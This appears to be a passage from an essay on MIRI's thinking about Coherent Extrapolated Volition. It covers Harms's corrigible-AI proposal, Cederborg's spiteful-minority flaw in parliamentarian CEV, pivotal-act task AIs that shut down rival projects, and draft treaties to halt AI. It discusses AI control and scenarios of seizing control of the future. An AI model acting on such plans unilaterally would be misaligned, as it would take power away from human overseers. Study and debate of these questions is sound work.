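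This fits CEV well, since the 2004 design also left humanity free to change course later. But other procedures would fit just as well, so the supplement shows only that its authors still want a superintelligence to do something CEV might do. In late 2025, Habryka described the plan as a ban that would "maybe" lead to an enhancement programme, and he didn't mention a later step either.

### Not for baseline humans

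In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky said more about who should implement CEV than anything in the supplement does. After accepting Thomas Cederborg's point about the spiteful minority, he wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see this flaw and protest loudly, potentially including himself, was not reliably intelligent enough to implement CEV. More broadly, he wrote that CEV probably wasn't a good move for baseline humans, even with a long time to deliberate.

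He based this judgment partly on his own record. His entry had offered the bargaining model as a reason for vegans to trust CEV, and he conceded the flaw only after someone else pointed it out. If the author of CEV could miss a flaw that serious, a committee of his colleagues might miss another.

The note doesn't withdraw CEV as the final target. Yudkowsky can believe that nobody now alive could carry it out and still think it is the right goal. But the note does undercut a passage he wrote around 2016, still in the same entry, that describes CEV as something a project's members might choose for their second AI. The two passages are consistent only if the second AI comes much later than he once implied, or if more intelligent people build it.

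The note's words about long deliberation matter most because much of MIRI's earlier plan was about gaining time. Running people as uploads would speed up their thinking without making them more intelligent. By the note's standard, an unmodified upload is still a baseline human and probably shouldn't implement CEV, even after centuries of thought.

Yudkowsky's note was a single sentence at the end of a technical correction, hedged with "probably", so it wasn't a formal change of policy, but it was more than a passing mood. He had written it by 19 August 2023, when LessWrong's copy of the Arbital entry last changed. A few months later, Bourgon reported that Yudkowsky and Soares thought present-day humans shouldn't attempt even ordinary technical alignment. CEV is harder than that, so this broader statement supports the note.

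Soares seems to have become more pessimistic as well. In 2022 he wrote that finding a good process to hand the future to didn't seem "that tricky", because there were so many careful and indirect ways to do it. He may still think so, since choosing such a process could be easy even if building a machine that follows it is very hard.

### Has Yudkowsky disavowed CEV?

In 2026, a LessWrong commenter wrote that anyone who mentions CEV should add that its creator, Yudkowsky, disavowed it almost immediately. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had definitely not disavowed it, and that many people would still defend CEV, for example as a reference point for sharing the gains from AI fairly. The second commenter guessed that the first had misread Yudkowsky's advice against using CEV for a first superintelligence.

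In a remark quoted in the exchange, Yudkowsky says he has written CEV off "as a potential option for a baby's first try". He calls it a luxury target and expects the people building AI to fail even at strawberry alignment. Because he rules CEV out only as a first try, he is restating the position he has held since about 2016 in harsher language, not abandoning CEV.

The commenter was instead thinking of the shorter of LessWrong's two entries on CEV, which says that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost as soon as he published it in 2004, because he had confused the process that the AI runs first with a pleasant world to live in. The other participant couldn't tell where this claim came from.

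The claim that Yudkowsky withdrew CEV comes from the 2004 paper and is half right. After two days he withdrew his rules about how much agreement the AI needs, but not CEV itself, and about ten years later he wrote a long defence of CEV.

The first commenter then accepted that "disavowed" was probably the wrong word, but still believed that Yudkowsky disliked the term, and preferred "human values". Nobody in the exchange quoted Yudkowsky to support this, so it is only a guess. Soares had a reason to avoid the term in public, and Bensinger prefers to say "vaguely CEV-like". Even if Yudkowsky does dislike the term, that would not mean he had disavowed the idea.

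The commenter's more serious complaint was about the idea itself, because people would get different answers if they extrapolated in different directions or idealized humans in different ways. But the commenter didn't think this was worth settling yet, because no developer seemed likely to aim a first AI at human values.

### Harms's AI with no values of its own

In 2024, Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, proposed that the first AI's only goal should be corrigibility. The AI would treat itself as a possibly flawed tool and try to help its users find and fix its mistakes. In the usual approach, an AI has to accept correction while pursuing a separate goal, such as curing cancer, which gives it a reason to resist.

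He illustrates the difference with a shopping trip. Alice is sad, and she has written on her blog that ice cream cheers her up. She sends her AI to buy groceries, and because of a sale, there is money left over. An AI that fully shared her values would buy ice cream with it, but a corrigible AI would not, because she didn't ask for any. Even if the corrigible AI were certain that Alice wanted a cure for cancer, it would try to make her able to cure cancer if she chose, rather than set out to do it for her.

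CEV would go much further than buying the ice cream, because it would act on wishes that Alice might have only after years of reflection. Still, Harms sees a place for such an AI later. He suggested that the people in charge could ask the corrigible AI to write a complete guide to building a superintelligence that robustly shares human values. They would then follow the guide with the AI's help and build an aligned Sovereign.

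This was only his second choice for what to do with the AI. He preferred surveillance and a ban, because he wanted a plan that people could trust while they were still confused about ethics. So Harms, like Yudkowsky in 2016, accepts a Sovereign with good values only as a later step. He didn't commit to CEV as the way to define those values.

Harms's plan depends heavily on who gives the orders. He liked to picture five people chosen by the world's governments for their wisdom, benevolence and stability. A critic doubted that governments could find five such people, and Harms admitted he didn't trust them to either. He thought he would have a good chance of finding them himself with a year, plenty of money and no outside pressure. He would look for older people who had been through severe strain without changing deeply and who could be persuaded by argument.

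The critic pointed out that choosing a wise candidate is much like testing an AI. Nobody knows exactly what wisdom is, and a candidate who seems wise in an interview may behave differently with power over the world. Harms replied that he had no special trick for recognizing wisdom and couldn't do it reliably if people were trying to deceive him.

Following the AI's guide would be hard too. The five would be baseline humans who had to judge a design for an AI far more complicated than the one that wrote it. MIRI's supplement rejects AI-written solutions to alignment because nobody could check them. Harms could answer that a corrigible AI would point out the weak places in its own guide. That helps only if the AI is corrigible, and even a corrigible AI can't report a flaw it hasn't noticed.

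Harms offers his plan in case people don't halt or slow AI development. In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, he called the plan extremely dangerous and said that slowing AI down would be much wiser, if people can do it. He also said that almost nobody had tested the plan and that he was looking for collaborators.

### The candidates compared

MIRI was the first intended builder of CEV. Since it gave up that role, its staff and people close to them have suggested several other builders.

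| Who would do it | Who suggested it | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project with its second AI | Yudkowsky, around 2016 | Rivals can agree on it in advance | The project's members may be baseline humans |
| Researchers running as uploads | A participant in the 2025 discussion, recalling MIRI's plan of about 2016 | They could do years of work in days | Speed alone doesn't make them more intelligent |
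| Humanity after long deliberation | MIRI in 2017, Soares in 2022 | Everyone has a say | Yudkowsky thinks time is not enough |
| A few trusted people with a corrigible AI | Harms in 2024 | They can correct the AI as they go | They have to judge work they may not understand |
| People of enhanced intelligence | Yudkowsky and Soares by early 2024, MIRI in 2025 | They might know when they are wrong | Everyone else has to trust them |

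Some of these suggestions are about different jobs. Humanity as a whole can decide that it wants CEV or something else, but somebody still has to do the engineering, and the 2023 note is mainly about that work. Uploading can also be a way to enhance people, since a brain that runs on a computer may be easier to alter. Bourgon gave uploading as an example of enhancement, whereas Yudkowsky's earlier example relied on speed. In 2022, Soares had mentioned both uploads and aligned AIs as ways to do much of humanity's thinking in little calendar time.

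All the statements best fit a plan in which governments halt AI, enhanced researchers solve alignment, and humanity then chooses what the superintelligence should do. CEV would be a strong candidate for that choice if Yudkowsky still believes what his Arbital entry says. But this plan is inferred from separate texts. The note says who should not implement CEV and the supplement says who should build an aligned superintelligence, but neither says that enhanced people should run CEV.

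If enhanced humans implemented CEV, ordinary people would still have to rely on their character, because people who aren't intelligent enough to implement CEV probably aren't intelligent enough to check it either. MIRI takes the fear of a power grab seriously. It suggests starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly, and having them work in a well-designed institution, but it doesn't say who would choose them or who could stop them.

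## Would the time gained be enough to get the target right?

Since about 2016, MIRI has wanted people to gain time first, through a task AI or a treaty, and settle a superintelligence's final goal later. This works only if the delay lasts and people use it to find the flaws in CEV and its rivals. Thomas Cederborg doubts they can count on either. He thinks even a perfectly successful task AI might gain little time, so people should study possible goals now. His main evidence is the flaw he found in CEV, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2023.

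### How one per cent could take everything

CEV needs a way to combine the wishes of people who disagree. Yudkowsky borrowed one from Bostrom, who had suggested in 2009 that a person unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. In Yudkowsky's version, the delegates represent people and bargain over what the AI will do. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, calls this parliamentarian CEV.

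The delegates have to bargain as if the AI would draw one vote at random and carry it out. The AI never does this, but the assumption protects minorities, because a majority that ignored them would have to expect that it might lose everything.

It also protects people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky gives an example in his note on Arbital. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create Hell for everybody else. To the other 99 per cent, Heaven is worth 1 point, nothing at all is worth 0, and Hell is worth -100. If they fail to reach a deal, they can expect

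$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up everything to avoid the draw, and the 1 per cent can take the whole future in return for not creating Hell.

The more harm the minority wants to do, the more it can demand. If Hell were worth only -50, the draw would be worth 0.49 to everyone else, and they would refuse any deal worth less than that. At -10,000, the draw would be worth -99.01, and they would accept a guaranteed outcome almost as bad as the original Hell. Cederborg sees practically no limit to this, because a clever enough AI can always think of something worse. He concludes that parliamentarian CEV could be far worse than extinction even if it worked as intended.

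Learning more and thinking for longer may well change the minds of most people who want to torture others, but a defender of CEV needs it to change nearly all of them. If the Hell they want is a million times as bad as Heaven is good, one person in a million who still wants it is enough to cancel out the good.

Bostrom's original parliament hardly has this problem, because few people believe in a moral theory that calls for thwarting other theories. But among billions of people, some will want others to suffer. The Arbital entry dates from 2016, so the flaw was in public view for about seven years.

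### Which versions have the flaw

The flaw affects versions of CEV in which people bargain in a parliament under the threat of a random dictator. Neither the 2004 paper nor June Ku's scheme uses such a parliament. Other ways of combining wishes have their own problems, and Cederborg describes several in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025).

If the designers replace the random draw with majority rule, 51 per cent of people could have the other 49 per cent tortured, even if the majority only mildly liked the idea. If the designers instead allow only deals that leave nobody worse off, the AI has no permissible option, including doing nothing, because among billions of people somebody will always lose.

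Another method scores every possible future for each person, rescales the scores so that each person's have the same variance, and adds them up. Suppose Bob wants one exact future, which scores 1, and finds all the others equally worthless, so they score 0. If there are 10^24 possible futures (an invented number), his scores hardly vary, so the AI has to multiply them by about a trillion. An ordinary person who likes about half of the futures and dislikes the rest has a gap of about 2 points between good and bad after rescaling. Bob's trillion points then outweigh the wishes of all eight billion other people combined.

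Cederborg's own fix would give each person some control over wishes about them. The AI would ignore any wish about Steve unless the wish showed concern for his welfare or he approved of it. A fanatic could no longer threaten Steve with Hell, because the AI would ignore the fanatic's wish to punish him.

Cederborg also claims more broadly that any AI designed to do what a group wants, including every version of CEV, is bad for the group's members, because each of them has almost no say over the AI's goals for them. This claim is less certain than the arithmetic about the 1 per cent, because a version of CEV that acted only where nearly everyone agreed would protect most minorities without giving each person a veto, though it might not protect somebody whom nearly everyone hated.

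Yudkowsky agreed that the flaw was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator, and took it as a sign that CEV should wait for more intelligent people. Cederborg concluded nearly the opposite, that ordinary people should look for more flaws, because an ordinary person had found this one and describing it had probably removed most of the danger from that version.

### Time pressure without any rivals

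Cederborg and Nguyen (2024) explain in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* why alignment target analysis can't safely wait for a task AI. This analysis means asking what would happen if somebody successfully gave a Sovereign a particular goal. A task AI could stop every rival project, but the people controlling it might still have reasons to hurry.

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Cederborg (2024) illustrates this with a group of enhanced people who keep improving their method of enhancement. As a precaution, they try each new version on only a quarter of the group. They then launch a limited AI that uploads them, keeps them sane and permanently removes every outside threat. A majority can vote to launch a Sovereign or to take away some members' votes. The group already has a popular design for a Sovereign and plans to study it for as long as necessary.

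After the upload, the newest generation realises that the latest enhancement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may take away its votes, and with them its say in matters such as how the Sovereign extrapolates people. It therefore has a reason to push for an immediate launch. Its members are the most capable people there and probably the most persuasive. They could truthfully argue that waiting is dangerous because the next enhancement might produce someone with alien values.

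Ordinary politics could create the same pressure. Suppose a task AI will allow a Sovereign only if two-thirds of voters approve it in a referendum. A party that has 70 per cent support and is losing one point a year would have about three years to launch the Sovereign it prefers. A coalition of governments might hurry because it expects to collapse after an election.

John Wentworth objected that an act isn't pivotal unless it gains ample time. Another reader pointed out that Arbital's definition requires only a drastic improvement in the odds, and Wentworth agreed. Cederborg changed his title anyway, because he didn't want to imply that launching the limited AI had been good. Wentworth's original definition would not have helped the people in Cederborg's story, because they would still have had to find out whether their act gained ample time.

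### Whether smarter people or AIs would find the flaws

MIRI could answer that enhanced researchers would need less time. Cederborg replies that building an AI that pursues a chosen goal and finding the flaws in that goal are different skills. An engineer who can put a man on the moon, for example, may be poor at predicting how the landing will affect society. Enhancement might improve the first skill without improving the second, or might make the second worse. The best of a few hundred enhanced people might also be worse at finding flaws than the best of eight billion ordinary people.

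Cederborg and Nguyen raise a different objection to relying on AI assistants. To help people get "what we want", an AI needs a rule for what "we" want when people disagree, and choosing that rule is a large part of the problem. If its makers have chosen a bad rule, the AI will help people pursue a bad goal. If they haven't chosen one, it can still look for errors, but it may not recognise a disastrous proposal. Cederborg and Nguyen accept that a carefully built assistant could speed up the work somewhat.

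These scenarios show that a successful task AI might not gain much time, but they don't show how likely that is. Cederborg acknowledges that every added detail makes his story less probable. He argues that anyone who thinks the present state of knowledge is safe has to rule out every story of this kind. People can't do that for almost any risk, but he doesn't need such a strict standard, because he is asking only for a small research effort. He knew of no research project devoted to the subject, and a few people could start one without taking much away from other work.

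One reader who liked Cederborg's discovery still doubted that a real superintelligence would have goals as neat as parliamentarian CEV. If people can't give an AI the goal they choose, finding flaws in possible goals won't protect them. Cederborg accepts this limit. His work matters if MIRI's other problems turn out to be solvable, and only then could anyone run CEV.

### Whether the race would restart

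Wei Dai, who had opposed MIRI's earlier plan to build a Sovereign, doubts that a pivotal act would stop the race at all. He wrote in 2025 that if an AI burned all the GPUs, everyone would start building new ones and the race would restart the day after. He also doubts that there is any good task to give the AI, including the one Yudkowsky keeps secret.

The objection is strong against burning GPUs once, because the chip factories and the people who wanted the chips would still be there. Many of those people would also be furious, which would make it harder to agree on anything during the time gained. The objection is weaker against Yudkowsky's fuller version, which also blocks new GPU clusters. But somebody would have to control the block, and they would face the internal pressure that Cederborg describes.

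Even a temporary stop might be worthwhile if people came out of it with better judgment. Dai makes this argument for an agreed pause, which he thinks could build the institutions for a second one and show that pausing is possible. A short pause could lead to a long one if people used it to understand the risk well enough to keep AI on hold until it was safe. Someone who disagreed feared that a pause that produced nothing would discourage people from trying again, and thought that pausing just after GPT-4 would have produced almost nothing useful.

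A negotiated halt seems to answer Dai's objection better than burning GPUs, because it can also cover the factories and the research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs, down to a hundredth of that size. The coalition would find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

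The coalition would also ban research that makes AI more capable. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, in about two and a half years one chip could do what 16 can do now, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. A single discovery could also bring a sudden jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, moved progress forward by about two years.

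This draft would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government that broke the agreement might therefore be able to move quickly. If the coalition dismantled both the chips and the factories, such a government might need a decade or more to rebuild. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another safeguard, suggested by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues. Each country would hold a kill switch for its rival's new data centres, or the rivals would build them in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the other's new computing power without starting a war.

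These measures would make a restart harder only if governments agreed to them, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares think some governments might go ahead despite a ban, and call for strict enforcement.

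A halt could also come under the kind of pressure Cederborg describes. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders who fear that a secret project will build superintelligence despite the agreement, and who consider abandoning it and building one themselves. Such leaders would probably use whatever goal was available. The draft suggests conditions for ending the halt, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work. It doesn't include any agreement on what goal the superintelligence should have, so the coalition could meet every condition and still choose one with a hidden flaw.

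### How long would be enough

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's governance researchers describe a halt with no set end date. It would last until there is justified confidence that AI development can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades of research. Scher and colleagues think five years could reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. They want an agreement that can last for decades, since leaders could decide later that a shorter halt was acceptable.

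Kokotajlo's team would settle for less. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a scenario where superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment and spread the technology's power widely.

A decade might be enough if present-day researchers and their AIs can do the work, but probably not if the work has to wait for more intelligent people. Children selected as embryos at the start of the decade would still be in primary school at the end of it. Enhancing adults or uploading them might be faster, but nobody can do either yet. Steven Byrnes understands Yudkowsky to hope for an extra decade or two at most. After two decades, the first of those children would just be reaching adulthood.

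Dai wants people to keep AI on hold until the overall risk is acceptable, and he expects the later years of a long pause to be especially valuable. One of his reasons is that a good future may depend on solving several problems. He compares a chance of success $f(x) = 1 - 1/2^{1 + x/10}$ with its fourth power. If $x$ is in years, $f$ could be the chance of solving one problem, and $f^4$ the chance of solving four equally hard and independent ones:

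| Years of delay | One problem | Four problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

The first decade helps the most when there is only one problem to solve. With four, the second decade adds slightly more than the first, and people who stopped after ten years would probably still fail. The formula is only an illustration, but choosing a goal is one more problem, and leaving it until the others are solved would use up more of the delay.

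Cederborg gives no number of years. He thinks people will have had enough time once they can reliably tell a good goal from one that would be worse than extinction. Nobody knows how long that will take or how long a stop would last, so he wants the work to start before the stop.
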